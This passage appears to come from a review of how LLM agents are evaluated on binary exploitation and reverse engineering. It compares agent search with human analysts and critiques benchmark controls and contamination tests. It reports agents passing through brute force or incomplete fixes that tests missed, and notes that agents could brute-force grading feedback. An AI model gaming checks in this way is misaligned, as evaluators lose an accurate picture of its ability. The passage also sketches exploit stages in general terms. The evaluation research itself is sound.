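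It is not entirely clear who ran the tests on Claude models. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic provided credits for using its models but had no part in the measurements. Anthropic writes that it ran the Claude models itself and gave the logs to the benchmark's authors, who verified the results. The two accounts may refer to different results.

ExploitBench can credit an agent for understanding it never writes down, but it gives the same credit to an agent that succeeds with its first input and one that needs a hundred. It also lets agents ask for a grade as often as they like, which could make brute force easier. Suppose an exploit has four steps, and a blind guess gets each one right one time in ten. An agent that learns only whether the whole exploit works will need 10,000 tries on average. If it learns after each try whether the current step is right, it will need about 40. Lee and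 Brumley limit this help by reporting only which abilities the agent has demonstrated, not what went wrong. Evaluators studying how an agent searches may still prefer to calculate stage scores after the run, so that the agent can't use them.

### Finding a flaw and failing to use it

*Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, a 2026 poster by Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama, uses stages to separate finding a flaw from exploiting it. They tested Claude Code and Codex on 28 challenges from competitions held after the models' training data ended, with up to three one-hour attempts at each. Two experts read the logs of failed runs and identified the last stage the agent had completed, settling disagreements by discussion.

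| Stage reached | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw | 27 | 26 |
| Confirmed it with a proof of concept | 26 | 26 |
| Discovered the memory addresses it needed | 15 | 18 |
| Gained useful control over memory | 12 | 19 |
| Captured the flag | 11 | 16 |

The agents found nearly every flaw, but Claude Code solved only 39% of the challenges and Codex 57%. The largest drop came when the agents had to find memory addresses. Operating systems load programs at random locations, so an attacker who can redirect a program often still has to find the address to send it to.

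In one failed run, Codex took control of where a program would go next but had skipped the stage of finding a valid address. The program crashed, and Codex kept redesigning its exploit until time ran out. Under a scoring system like Reveree's, a skipped stage may be a shortcut, but here it was a mistake because the exploit couldn't work without it. An evaluator therefore needs to know which stages a task requires before judging whether skipping one was good or bad.

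In another run, Claude Code triggered a flaw correctly, but doing so damaged the program's records of which memory was free, so every later step failed. Claude Code didn't recognise the cause and kept trying the same approach.

Agents may still be able to get past a stage where many runs stop. When Fujiwara and colleagues gave the agents two hours on the challenges they had failed, the number solved rose from 11 to 16 for Claude Code and from 16 to 23 for Codex. Some of this improvement may have come from the new attempts rather than the extra time.

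### When scoring the process changes the ranking

Some evaluators rate the quality of the whole search. *EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 48 security tasks in its first round of experiments. Each task had four to six subtasks worth a total of ten points, spread over four phases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6-Terra both earned 92% of the points for reconnaissance, the initial gathering of information, but for exploitation Sonnet earned 27% and Terra 77%. Sonnet finished last overall and Terra first, and the phase scores show that the gap between them arose after reconnaissance.

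Guo and colleagues also had language models rate each agent's log out of 100, with up to 20 points each for combining information, reasoning, using tools, choosing a sensible path and recovering from errors. When the researchers ranked the eight models by these ratings instead of task scores, only two pairs changed places. GPT-5.6-Luna moved ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro moved ahead of Qwen 3.7 Plus.

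The close agreement between the two rankings is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judges knew whether each agent had succeeded. Guo and colleagues told them not to mark an agent down just for missing the flag, but knowing the result may still have affected their ratings. The judges were also the same eight models that had attempted the tasks, and a judge's rating counted for more the better it had done on the task. With eight judges and no ties, the best solver's rating has a weight of 8/36, or 22%, and the worst solver's has 1/36, or 3%. If models prefer logs that resemble their own, this weighting favours the best solvers.

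The two changes in the ranking are also hard to interpret. The task score is an average over three runs, but the judges rated only one run per task, choosing a successful one if there was one. A model that only occasionally works well can therefore look better in the ratings than in its task score.

Process scores changed the ranking much more in a study of software repair. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,815 runs by eight models on 47 tasks. In 1,136 of those runs, the model produced a repair that passed the tests. The study compared each run with a map of several other successful runs on the same task, so an agent could follow any known route without losing points.

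The score also rewards agents for moving forward from exploring to editing to testing. One part of it is the share of moves between stages that go forward, multiplied by 1 − r/T, where r is the number of blind retries and T is the total number of transitions. An agent that makes six forward moves, two backward moves and two transitions within a stage, with two blind retries, gets 6/8 × (1 − 2/10) = 0.6 on this part.

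Sahoo and colleagues classified 122 of the successful runs, or 10.7%, as "Lucky Passes" because their overall score was below 47 out of 100. The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. All eight models changed rank when ordered by the quality of their successful runs instead of their pass rate. GPT-4o rose from eighth to third, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from third to sixth. The quality ranking stayed the same on the 22 tasks that every model had solved at least once, which suggests that GPT-4o didn't rise just because it succeeded only on easier tasks.

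In 42 of the 122 Lucky Passes, the agent used brute force, reaching a working repair through repeated, poorly organised attempts. These 42 runs made up 3.7% of all successful runs and used about 857,000 tokens on average. In another 41, the agent made an incomplete repair that the tests failed to catch. Nineteen were short runs in which the agent never tested its repair, and in five the agent explored far too much.

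In the remaining 15 runs, the agent took a valid route that differed from the ones on the map. This is the shortcut problem again. Leaving these runs out lowers the share of Lucky Passes to 9.4%. The map can also make poor work look normal, because it may include other Lucky Passes. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the maps without Lucky Passes, the share of runs they classified as lucky rose by about one percentage point.

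The label "Lucky" also reflects how a run looks rather than how much chance was involved. It may be given to an agent that works messily but succeeds every time, and withheld from one that works neatly after guessing right at the start. An evaluator could measure luck by checking whether models with a Lucky Pass on a task fail more often when they repeat it than models with a tidy success on the same task. The AgentLens data average nearly five runs per model and task, which is enough for a first attempt.

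## Agents and human analysts on the same binaries

An evaluator can also compare an agent's search with that of skilled people working on the same program, as Doria and colleagues did with nine models and two binaries. The best agents understood the programs about as well as the best people but moved through them very differently. Part of this difference comes from the tools and the small size of the programs, so it is not in itself evidence that the agents lack skill.

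### How skilled people search

In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019), 16 experienced reverse engineers repeated a recent analysis while an interviewer watched and asked about their decisions. The analysts usually began with an overview. Fifteen listed the text stored in the program and the system functions it called, and seven ran the program to see what it did. They then scanned the parts that looked most promising, without reading every line. When scanning raised a specific question, they tried to answer it with a small experiment, typically by running the program in a debugger with a chosen input. They used the answer to guide further scanning and repeated the cycle until they reached their goal.

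While scanning, the analysts looked for what researchers call beacons, familiar patterns that suggest what a piece of code does. One analyst, reading a function line by line, noticed that it filled an array with the numbers 0 to 51. He recognised a deck of cards and stopped reading, because he now knew enough about the function. Analysts also used rules of thumb, such as starting with the largest functions or ignoring one that was called from a hundred places, since it was probably a routine error check.

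None of the human analysts read more than 50 lines in full during the sessions. Fourteen renamed variables and took notes as they worked. Only one used automated fuzzing, and he waited until he understood the program well enough to aim the fuzzer at the parts he cared about.

The original analyses had taken several hours to several weeks, but the sessions lasted 70 minutes on average, so the demonstrations were probably tidier than the real searches. Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *RE-Mind* by recording 72 people as they analysed two small programs for the first time. The screen showed one basic block (a short stretch of instructions with no branches inside it) at a time and blurred the rest, so the researchers could measure what each person looked at and for how long.

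The two programs had 155 blocks in total, 94 of which mattered for the solution. The median expert never looked at 24 blocks, while the median novice skipped 6. Experts also dismissed about 22% of blocks after a single look of under two seconds, compared with 7% for novices. Only novices went through the functions one after another regardless of their role in the program. The fastest experts didn't survey the whole program first, although an overview might be more useful in a larger program.

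Experts made 1,368 block visits on average and novices made 4,326. Even the experts visited each block about nine times, partly because the blurring made every glance at a neighbouring block count as a new visit. Experts who returned to blocks more often took longer to finish (correlation 0.68).

Mantovani and colleagues counted everyone who finished within 172 minutes as an expert, so they were comparing fast people with slow ones. Their results show what the fast people did on these programs, but not that the same habits would make someone else faster.

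### Two programs and a seven-point test

The human data for the comparison with agents came from *Decompiling the Synergy*, by Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026). They recorded 24 experts and 24 novices working on two programs, RPC and Secrets, for a total of 109 hours. Each program has 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines of source code. The participants could read the programs in the IDA Pro disassembler but could not run them or use a debugger.

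RPC is a server that encodes, compresses and encrypts its messages. To get the flag, an analyst has to find the administrator's name in the program, notice that a secret key is easy to guess because it depends on the time, and work out which operations load the flag file. Secrets stores encrypted files for several users. A flaw in one of its commands exposes a fingerprint of the administrator's key, and the key depends on only two bytes. The best solution to Secrets therefore uses analysis to reduce the problem to a brute-force search of at most 65,536 possibilities.

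Participants only had to explain how to recover the flag, not actually recover it. Graders checked each explanation for seven points, such as identifying the flawed command. On RPC, three of the seven points were for naming standard algorithms. Someone who understood the encryption but didn't think its name worth mentioning would lose a point, while an agent that writes long reports would be less likely to lose it.

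Each participant had help from a language model on one of the two programs, chosen at random. The help nearly doubled the rate at which novices gained points but made little difference to experts.

### Three models match the best people

Doria and colleagues ran each of their nine models five times on each program. The agents also used IDA Pro without a debugger, and their instructions didn't suggest a strategy. GPT-5.1 graded all the explanations, and its grades matched the consensus of three human annotators on 94.5% of 200 sampled decisions.

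The human reference group for each program was the ten participants who scored the most points per minute on it. The comparison with the agents used only points. Since the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two groups are equal, the comparison used a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the agent is not much worse. A model passes when the data rule out an average agent score one point or more below the human average.

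| | RPC, points out of 7 | Secrets, points out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Ten lowest-ranked people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 |
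| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 |

GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed on both programs, and the other six models scored far lower. The three successful models were also much faster than the ten best people. They took an average of 10.5 minutes on RPC and 11.1 on Secrets, compared with 75.0 and 46.6 minutes for the people.

This is strong evidence that these models can understand small programs, but it comes from only two programs. The researchers also set the models' output to be as predictable as possible, so the five runs probably varied less than they would in normal use. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 6 on Secrets in all five runs.

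The human reference is also somewhat unclear. Ranking people by points per minute can exclude someone who understood everything but worked slowly. It is uncertain how many of the ten best had help from a language model. Doria and colleagues describe them as unassisted when comparing strategies, but the groups in their table of scores add up to all 48 participants, about half of whom had help on any one program. If this help affected the human scores, it probably raised them, so it is unlikely to have made the agents look better than they were.

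Contamination is a more serious concern, because both programs and their source code were public before training ended for some of the models. The grading criteria and the participants' explanations were not yet public, but a model that had memorized the source code could write a good explanation without them.

### Greedy fetching

To compare how people and agents moved through the programs, Doria and colleagues calculated four measures for each session:

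- Jump rate, J = jumps / all moves between functions
- Coverage, C = different functions viewed / all functions in the call graph
- Read share, Q = actions that read code / all analysis actions
- Revisit rate, R = repeat views of functions / all views of functions

A jump is a move between two functions that don't call each other and are at different depths in the call graph. A function's depth is the smallest number of calls needed to reach it from the program's start. A move between functions at the same depth that don't call each other counts as lateral.

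The table gives the median percentages for the three strongest models and the ten best people.

| Measure | RPC, agents | RPC, people | Secrets, agents | Secrets, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump rate | 82.1 | 6.7 | 73.9 | 31.4 |
| Coverage | 96.3 | 92.6 | 88.2 | 94.1 |
| Read share | 87.9 | 72.9 | 76.5 | 68.9 |
| Revisit rate | 8.0 | 85.6 | 5.9 | 76.8 |

The agents saw about as much of each program as the people did, but they jumped much more and hardly ever returned to a function. On RPC, 96.3% coverage means 26 of 27 functions. An agent with a revisit rate of 8% would need about 28 views to cover them. A person with a revisit rate of 85.6% would need about 174 views to cover 25 functions, or about seven views per function.

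Doria and colleagues call the agents' strategy greedy fetching. The agent quickly collects code from across the program, then reasons about it without going back for another look. Doria and colleagues also found no case in the best agents' logs of an agent renaming a function or adding a comment, although the tools allowed both. The best people did this repeatedly. Basque and colleagues found that, among people in general, those who recovered more names, types and comments by hand tended to understand the program better.

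The differences in jumping and revisiting are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers averaged the runs of each model and compared the three averages with the ten people. There are 286 ways to split these thirteen into groups of three and ten, and no other split produced as large a difference. The differences in coverage and read share were not statistically significant. Read share is also the hardest measure to compare, because one tool call and one click in IDA Pro can show different amounts of code.

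### The same search can look different

Jump and revisit rates partly measure how an agent or a person gets to the next function, rather than why they chose it. Suppose a program's main function calls A and B, A calls D, and an agent and a person both want to read main, A, D and B, in that order.

The agent can request each function by name. It views four functions in three moves, one of which, from D to B, is a jump, so its jump rate is 33% and its revisit rate is zero. The person reads D and then clicks back through A and main to reach the call to B. This takes six views and five moves, with no jumps and two repeat views, so the jump rate is zero and the revisit rate is 33%. Both read the same code in the same order, but these rates make their strategies look opposite.

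This can't explain the whole difference, since people can also pick a function from a list. Memory probably widens it. A person who opens a new function usually loses sight of the previous one. One of the analysts in the study by Votipka and colleagues said he could keep about two operations in his head and would write down anything beyond that. An agent still has the earlier code in its context, so it can compare two functions without reopening either. On RPC and Secrets, GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K3 used no more than 6% of their available context, so they had room to keep everything they had read.

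An agent may reconsider a function many times in its reasoning without making another tool call, so a low revisit rate doesn't show that it understood each function the first time.

Very different kinds of search can also produce a high jump rate. A program with 27 functions has 351 possible pairs. If 40 of those pairs had a call between them, someone who opened functions in random order would follow a call in about 11% of moves. The other 89% would be jumps or lateral moves, so the agents' jump rate of 82.1% may not be far from what random order would produce. But an agent also makes a jump when it finds a suspicious piece of text and goes straight to the function that uses it, which is a good use of evidence to narrow the search.

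Comparing the agents with human experts is also inconclusive. In the study by Mantovani and colleagues, faster analysts revisited code less, and by that measure the agents would look like experts. But faster analysts also skipped more code, while the agents read nearly everything. The best analysts also read nearly everything in RPC and Secrets, so high coverage was not a sign of poor analysis on these programs.

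### When there is little to search

An agent can read all of RPC in about 27 tool calls, so it saves little by being selective. The three commercial models averaged 26 calls per run across the two programs. An agent that chose functions carefully and one that opened every function in turn could leave very similar logs.

Doria and colleagues also tested the models without any search, by putting the program's entire decompiled code in the prompt and taking away the tools. On RPC, this raised the average score of Gemma 4 31B from 3.2 to 6.8 with code from IDA Pro's decompiler, and to a perfect 7.0 with code from Ghidra, another decompiler. Gemma could clearly understand the program, so its difficulty had been collecting the code and keeping track of it through the tools. Across all six open-weight models, IDA Pro's decompiled code raised the average by 2.7 points on RPC and 1.4 on Secrets.

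The three commercial models showed no reliable change as a group. The two strongest, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, had little room to improve on RPC because they were already close to 7. Two strong models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K3, scored significantly lower on Secrets when they were given the output of another decompiler, r2dec, instead of tools to explore for themselves.

Gemma's result limits what RPC can show about search, because a model given all the code can earn full marks without having to find the important parts. Greedy fetching can work well here because an agent that collects all the code then faces the same task that Gemma solved.

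### Reading less when the code is clearer

A different experiment gives better evidence that the strong agents were choosing what to read. Doria and colleagues kept the same tools but made the decompiler command return each requested function's original source code, with the programmer's names and types, instead of the decompiler's approximation.

The three strongest models then read much less. On RPC, their coverage dropped from 89.0% to 65.0%, and on Secrets it fell by more than half, from 73.1% to 33.3%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table above, which are medians.) Their read share also fell, from 81.1% to 70.2% on RPC and from 70.5% to 58.3% on Secrets. The agents jumped less too, though only the change on RPC was statistically significant.

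The agents understood the programs as well as before, even though they opened only a third of the functions on Secrets. Their understanding scores rose by an average of 0.27 points on RPC and 0.07 on Secrets, and the data ruled out a change of more than one point in either direction.

This fits better with agents opening functions as they need them than with agents opening every function on a list, because clearer code would not make the list shorter. In decompiled code, a name like sub_40089a doesn't indicate what the function does, so the agent may have to open it. If the source code calls the same function derive_key, the name may be enough. Greedy fetching would then be a reasonable response to code that gives little information about the functions it calls, rather than a fixed habit.

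Contamination is another possible explanation. The models might have seen the original source in training, so seeing it again could have helped them recognise the program and stop reading early. Repeating the experiment with unpublished programs would rule this out.

Coverage gives every function the same weight, so it can't show whether the functions the agents stopped reading were needed for the solution. If the agents kept opening the needed functions and skipped mainly the others, this would be strong evidence of selection. If they skipped both kinds equally often, they may have understood the skipped functions from their names alone, or remembered them.

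### When the program no longer fits

An agent can read a whole program only if it fits in the agent's context. To find out how often programs fit, Doria and colleagues collected 4,000 real binaries, 1,000 each from Windows system files, Windows applications, Linux system files and Linux applications. They decompiled each one completely and counted the tokens.

Decompiled code filled or exceeded the context of models that can take in at least a million tokens for 1.9% of Linux system files and 39.1% of Windows applications. The smallest models tested, which can run on a single graphics processor, have smaller contexts, and the code was too large for them in 20.5% of Linux applications and 66.6% of Windows applications. Disassembled code took up about twice as much space as decompiled code, so agents that rely on it will reach the limit sooner.

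Most of the binaries would therefore fit in context, at least for the largest models. But a program that fills 95% of the context leaves little room for instructions, tool outputs and reasoning, and a model may miss connections between distant pieces of code long before its context is full. The strongest agents used so little of their context on RPC and Secrets that their scores give almost no evidence of how well they would handle a program fifteen times the size.

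Once a program no longer fits in the agent's context, the agent has to decide what to read, what to keep and what to reread. This also changes how to interpret the revisit rate. On a small program, an agent that never returns to a function may still have its code in context. Once the harness has replaced that code with a summary, the agent has only the summary unless it returns. A higher revisit rate could then mean that the agent is carefully checking particular details, or that it has lost track of what it knew. An evaluator should therefore calculate the rate separately for code that is still in context and code that has been removed.

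### Experts read the agents' logs

People did much better than agents on a harder set of programs, *CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 432 programs encrypts the user's input and compares the result with a stored value. The agent earns 25 points each for identifying the cipher, extracting the key, writing code that reproduces the encryption and recovering the correct input. The programs cover 48 ciphers, and the hardest versions disguise the constants that usually identify a cipher.

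On 48 of the hardest programs, a team of three human experts scored an average of 92.2 out of 100. GPT-5.4, the best of the eight models, scored 47.6, even though the researchers counted the best of its three attempts. The experts had up to two hours per program, while the agents had up to 30 rounds and 600,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 scored 62.7 on what appear to be the same programs when it used OpenAI's Codex instead of the researchers' own harness. GPT-5.4 is now several versions old, so the gap with people may have narrowed further.

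Chen and colleagues also had human experts read six of the agents' logs, including successes, failures and runs that got stuck. The experts noticed that agents often went straight from a few clues to the name of one cipher, then kept trying to confirm it. A human analyst would more often keep several candidates in mind and look for a detail that distinguishes them. One analyst in the study by Votipka and colleagues suspected that a program used the Blowfish cipher, so he ran the program and a public version of Blowfish on the same data and compared the results.

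The models' wrong answers suggest that early commitment wasn't rare, though six selected logs can't show how common it is. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly identified the cipher as AES 306 times and GPT-5.2 did so 181 times, often when the cipher was a less familiar one with a similar structure. The agents seem to have relied on recognition and stopped too soon, rather than used brute force, because their clues were real but didn't distinguish AES from similar ciphers.

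The same quick recognition can also work very well. In one successful run, GPT-5.4 identified the Serpent cipher from the structure of its calculations, although the program disguised its constants. A conventional tool that searches for known constants could identify only one of the 48 ciphers in the disguised versions. GPT-5.4 almost certainly used what it had learned about Serpent in training, but human experts also apply general knowledge to unfamiliar programs when they use beacons.

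The experts found the agents less flexible when one part of a task was blocked. With some types of cipher, an analyst can recover the input without knowing exactly which cipher the program uses. A person who couldn't identify the cipher might move on, while some agents kept trying to confirm its name even when they had enough information to finish. The scoring may have encouraged this, since naming the cipher was worth as many points as recovering the input.

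Agents also tried approaches people would rarely attempt in the time available, such as quickly writing elaborate scripts or using a solver to work backwards from the program's conditions. A person might consider this wasteful, but it takes an agent much less effort. A solver that works on conditions the agent extracted from the code depends on analysis, as a well-aimed fuzzer does, even if it checks a huge number of possibilities.

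Across 9,605 attempts, those with no debugger calls averaged 32.6 points, and those with eight or more averaged 12.5. Chen and colleagues don't think debugging caused the low scores. From reading the logs, they concluded that successful agents usually used the debugger to check a specific idea, as human analysts do, while failing agents often set breakpoints, read a few instructions and started again. Harder programs probably also led to more debugging, so a high count alone doesn't show that an agent was lost. To tell, an evaluator would have to check whether each debugger result changed what the agent did next.

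## Experiments that change the budget, the tools or the clues

In the CREBench experiment, attempts with many debugger calls scored lower, but harder programs may have caused both the frequent debugging and the low scores. An evaluator could test whether the debugger itself affects scores by rerunning the same agents on the same programs without it. The programs would be equally hard, so a consistent change in the scores would have to come from removing the debugger.

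Experiments like this can also test how an agent searches, because skilled analysis and brute force should respond differently to the same change. Extra budget should help brute force only by allowing more tries, but it should help analysis most when the old limit cut off a promising line of reasoning. Removing the tools for reading code should severely hamper an agent that analyses the program but hardly affect one that only feeds it inputs.

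Evaluators need to track what agents do as well as whether they succeed. When Doria and colleagues replaced decompiled code with the original source, the strongest models scored about the same but opened far fewer functions.

### More money, more rounds and no giving up

Benkraouda and colleagues repeated failed runs from their Reveree experiments with one limit relaxed. They raised the budget from $3 to $5 per challenge for runs that had run out of money, and the cap on planning rounds from 30 to 50 for GPT-5 runs that had reached it. Codex usually stopped early, so they told it to keep going.

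| Model | Change | Failed runs repeated | Share that then succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Told to persist | 47 | 15% |
| Codex | Told to persist and not to give up | 41 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5 instead of $3 | 28 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | $5 instead of $3 | 29 | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 50 rounds instead of 30 | 9 | 11% |

Most of the other runs either used up the larger allowance or ran into a different limit. Codex stopped giving up but ran out of rounds, and GPT-5 ran out of money once it had enough rounds. Benkraouda and colleagues infer that the agents mostly lacked competence rather than resources.

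### The missing control

Each of the original failures came from a single run, so some of them may have been bad luck. Suppose an agent always solves 40 of 100 challenges, never solves another 40, and solves each of the remaining 20 half the time. On its first run it will fail about 50 challenges, including about ten that it could have solved.

Now suppose the agent's true success rate stays at 50%, and the evaluator repeats the 50 failures with a larger budget that makes no difference. About five will succeed anyway, so the larger budget will seem to have rescued 10% of the failures. If the evaluator repeats the 50 successes instead, about five will fail, and any change the evaluator made will seem to have done harm.

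An experiment that reruns failed challenges with a change also needs a control that reruns them the same number of times without it. Suppose 50 challenges failed with a $3 budget. If five succeed when rerun at $3 and five at $5, there is no sign that the extra money helped. If five succeed at $3 and 15 at $5, the extra money probably accounts for about ten of the successes. The evaluator should also rerun the original successes under both conditions, because a change that helps some runs may make others fail.

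If the control showed that all of Reveree's rescues were due to luck, the extra allowances would have been useless, which would support part of the researchers' conclusion. But it would also mean that the agents could solve the rescued challenges within the old limits on another try, so those failures were not beyond their competence.

The samples are also small. Opus solved only four of its 28 failed challenges with the larger budget. Even if it had solved none of them in a rerun with the original budget, the difference could be luck. If the budget had no effect, each of the four successes would be equally likely to occur in either set of reruns, and all four would occur in the same set one time in eight.

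### How often results change by themselves

Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex three times, unchanged, on each of 20 CyberBinGym tasks, which is enough to estimate how often a plain rerun succeeds. When one run failed to capture the flag, another run with the same budget and instructions captured it about 9% of the time, which is close to Reveree's rescue rates. For the easier goal of triggering the flaw, a rerun succeeded after 47% of failures.

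Successes were just as unstable. After one run captured the flag, another failed to 71% of the time, although this figure rests on only seven successful runs. The tasks and harness differed from Reveree's, so these numbers can't replace the missing control, but they show that luck could affect results enough to matter.

Results also vary in tests of ordinary programming. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares two web development set-ups that differed only after the agent's first attempt failed, when a simulated user stepped in to help in one of them. The first attempts should therefore have had the same results, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one set-up and failed in the other. With another model, the figure was 12.7%. Both models ran at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from the choice of words.

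In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran each set-up ten times on 500 software repair tasks. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their text, and small early differences grew into different strategies. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) varied the set-up and ran each version five times. About 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from differences between runs of the same version.

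Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise, but it helps much less in an experiment limited to 28 failures or to 20 successes.

### How large an increase is a fair test?

Raising a budget from $3 to $5 also tests only a small part of what more resources might do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five runs per task and up to 50 million tokens per run. Much larger budgets substantially improved performance, especially for newer models. The paper also warns that a lack of improvement may come from limits on turns or time, or from poor handling of a full context. Raising one of Reveree's limits at a time left the others in place, so the experiment can't show what would happen if all of them rose tenfold.

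McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with several shorter ones, though not on the cyber tasks. Splitting the budget helped least on tasks where the agent worked in a persistent environment, such as repairing software. This fits with agents building on what they learn during a run, because an agent that learned nothing would do equally well either way.

Evaluators can test a lower budget without the expense and random variation of a rerun. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) takes completed runs and works out which of them would have succeeded under a lower limit. For Reveree, an evaluator could give every run $5 and record how much it had spent when it succeeded. A success at $4.20 would have been a failure under the old limit. This works only if the agent doesn't know its budget, since an agent that expects to run out may work differently. On Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag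 challenges, the success rate kept rising with the budget when measured this way.

An evaluator can also let the agent reason more at each step. Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex on 20 tasks with reasoning switched off and at its maximum. With maximum reasoning, Codex triggered the flaw on 18 tasks and captured five flags, compared with 6 tasks and no flags without reasoning. If reasoning made no difference, a gap as wide as the one between 6 and 18 tasks would appear by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

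In the logs of one task, Codex with maximum reasoning found a length that the program failed to check before copying data, confirmed the mistake and built a working attack. Without reasoning, it spent the run sending varied inputs to a different part of the program and never reached the flawed code. Removing the reasoning seems to have replaced analysis with brute force in this task, although the second run also lost some of its budget to tool calls that timed out.

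However, a run with maximum reasoning cost $31.42 on average and a run without reasoning cost $2.33, so one run with reasoning cost about as much as 13 without it. Comparing one reasoning run with 13 runs without reasoning would be a fairer test of analysis against repeated attempts.

### Asking for the flag without the program

To measure contamination, Benkraouda and colleagues gave models only the description of each challenge and asked for the flag. A model with no program and no tools can't analyse anything, so a correct answer almost certainly comes from memory.

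Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced two of the 27 picoCTF flags exactly (7.4%). It also partially matched 25.9%, meaning its answer shared at least four consecutive characters with the real flag. GPT-5 and Codex produced no exact flags but partially matched 25.9% and 18.5%. On the harder NYU-CTF collection, no model produced an exact flag, and at most 3.3% of answers were partial matches.

The two exact flags are strong evidence of memorisation. The partial matches are weaker evidence because a flag is often a phrase related to the puzzle, so a model might guess four characters of it from the description.

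The near-zero result on NYU-CTF also does not rule out other kinds of memory. Many published solutions explain the method step by step, and a model could remember which cipher a puzzle uses without remembering the flag. It might also recognise a puzzle only after seeing its code. An agent with either kind of memory would fail this test but still have an unfair advantage when given the program.

### Changing the name and the description

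Benkraouda and colleagues then checked whether agents relied on familiar wording. They took the challenges each model had solved, changed either the name or the wording of the description but not the program, and ran the model again. On picoCTF, no model lost more than 5% of its solved challenges, but the losses on NYU-CTF were larger.

| Model | Lost after renaming | Lost after rewording |
|---|---|---|
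| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Codex | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 30.0% | 25.0% |

Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the agents use surface cues but that most of their successes reflect genuine analysis. Both parts of this conclusion need the control described above. The test gave each model only challenges it had just solved, so every model started at 100% and luck could only lower its score.

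The sets were also small. The percentages are consistent with Opus losing 2 of 26 challenges after renaming, Codex losing 3 of 16 and GPT-5 losing 6 of 20. In the invented example, 10% of successes disappeared with nothing changed, which is more than Opus lost. GPT-5's loss is harder to explain by chance, but if GPT-5 repeated its successes only 80% of the time, it would lose six or more of 20 about one time in five, even with the original names.

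A real drop in performance would not prove memorisation either. One NYU-CTF challenge has "whataxor" in its name, which hints that the program scrambles data with an operation called XOR. An agent that does worse without this name may have lost a legitimate clue. Success without the name would not rule out memorisation, because the agent may have recognised the program itself, which stayed the same.

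In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled version of this experiment, though with Python source code instead of binaries. They wrote software that alters a program's text without changing what it does, applied it to 16 challenges and tested 13 model configurations. Each configuration attempted every version, including the original, five times, which gave 1,040 attempts for each type of change and 1,040 for the unaltered programs.

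Replacing the names of all functions, variables and classes barely changed the success rate, which was 98.0% on the originals and 97.3% on the renamed versions, with almost completely overlapping uncertainty ranges. Meaningful names help only a searcher that reads code for its meaning, but this result is weak evidence of brute force. The challenges were easy enough for the models to solve nearly every time, and an agent can work out what a short function does from its operations.

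Honarvar and colleagues also added code that never affected the result, which makes a program more complicated without making the solution longer. Useless functions lowered success only to 94.3%, and useless loops lowered it to 88.5%. A mixture of loops, conditions, functions and comments lowered it to 64.0%, although it added about as much text as one type alone. The agents therefore had more trouble with the variety of the added text than with its length.

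The agents also ran nearly twice as many commands on the mixed versions, 8,776 compared with 4,440. They used grep, a tool that searches text for a word or pattern, 1,786 times, compared with no more than 26 times on the originals. In one log, the agent searched for functions that convert between bytes and numbers, then read the lines around each match. An agent doing skilled analysis should respond to clutter this way, using what it knows about the problem to skip most of the text.

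Across all versions, 97.9% of failures came from reaching the 200,000-token limit, and wrong answers were rare. Some of the lower scores may therefore reflect a budget too small for the longer search, so it would be worth varying the budget and the clutter together.

### Taking away the decompiler

*Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection* (Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents need a decompiler. It used 24 puzzles from 2025 competitions, each a program that checks whether a flag or input is correct. Claude Code and Codex attempted every puzzle both with and without a decompiler, making up to three attempts and stopping at the first success. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro, whose tools the researchers couldn't control, attempted each puzzle under only one condition and solved 19.

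Claude Code solved 15 of the 24 puzzles with the decompiler and 17 without it, while Codex solved 14 either way. Across the 48 combinations of agent and puzzle, four results changed, each on a different puzzle. Without the decompiler, three went from unsolved to solved and one from solved to unsolved. A larger share of results changed in *WatchPoint*, even though the setup there stayed the same. However, allowing three attempts should make results steadier here.

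Nishizaka and colleagues argue that the decompiler sometimes hurt performance. In one puzzle, the logic was hidden in C++ error handling, and the decompiled code left out details that the agent needed. Claude Code failed with the decompiler but succeeded by reading the processor instructions. This explanation is plausible, but chance would also often produce a three-to-one split among four changes, and the test has no rerun under unchanged conditions for comparison.

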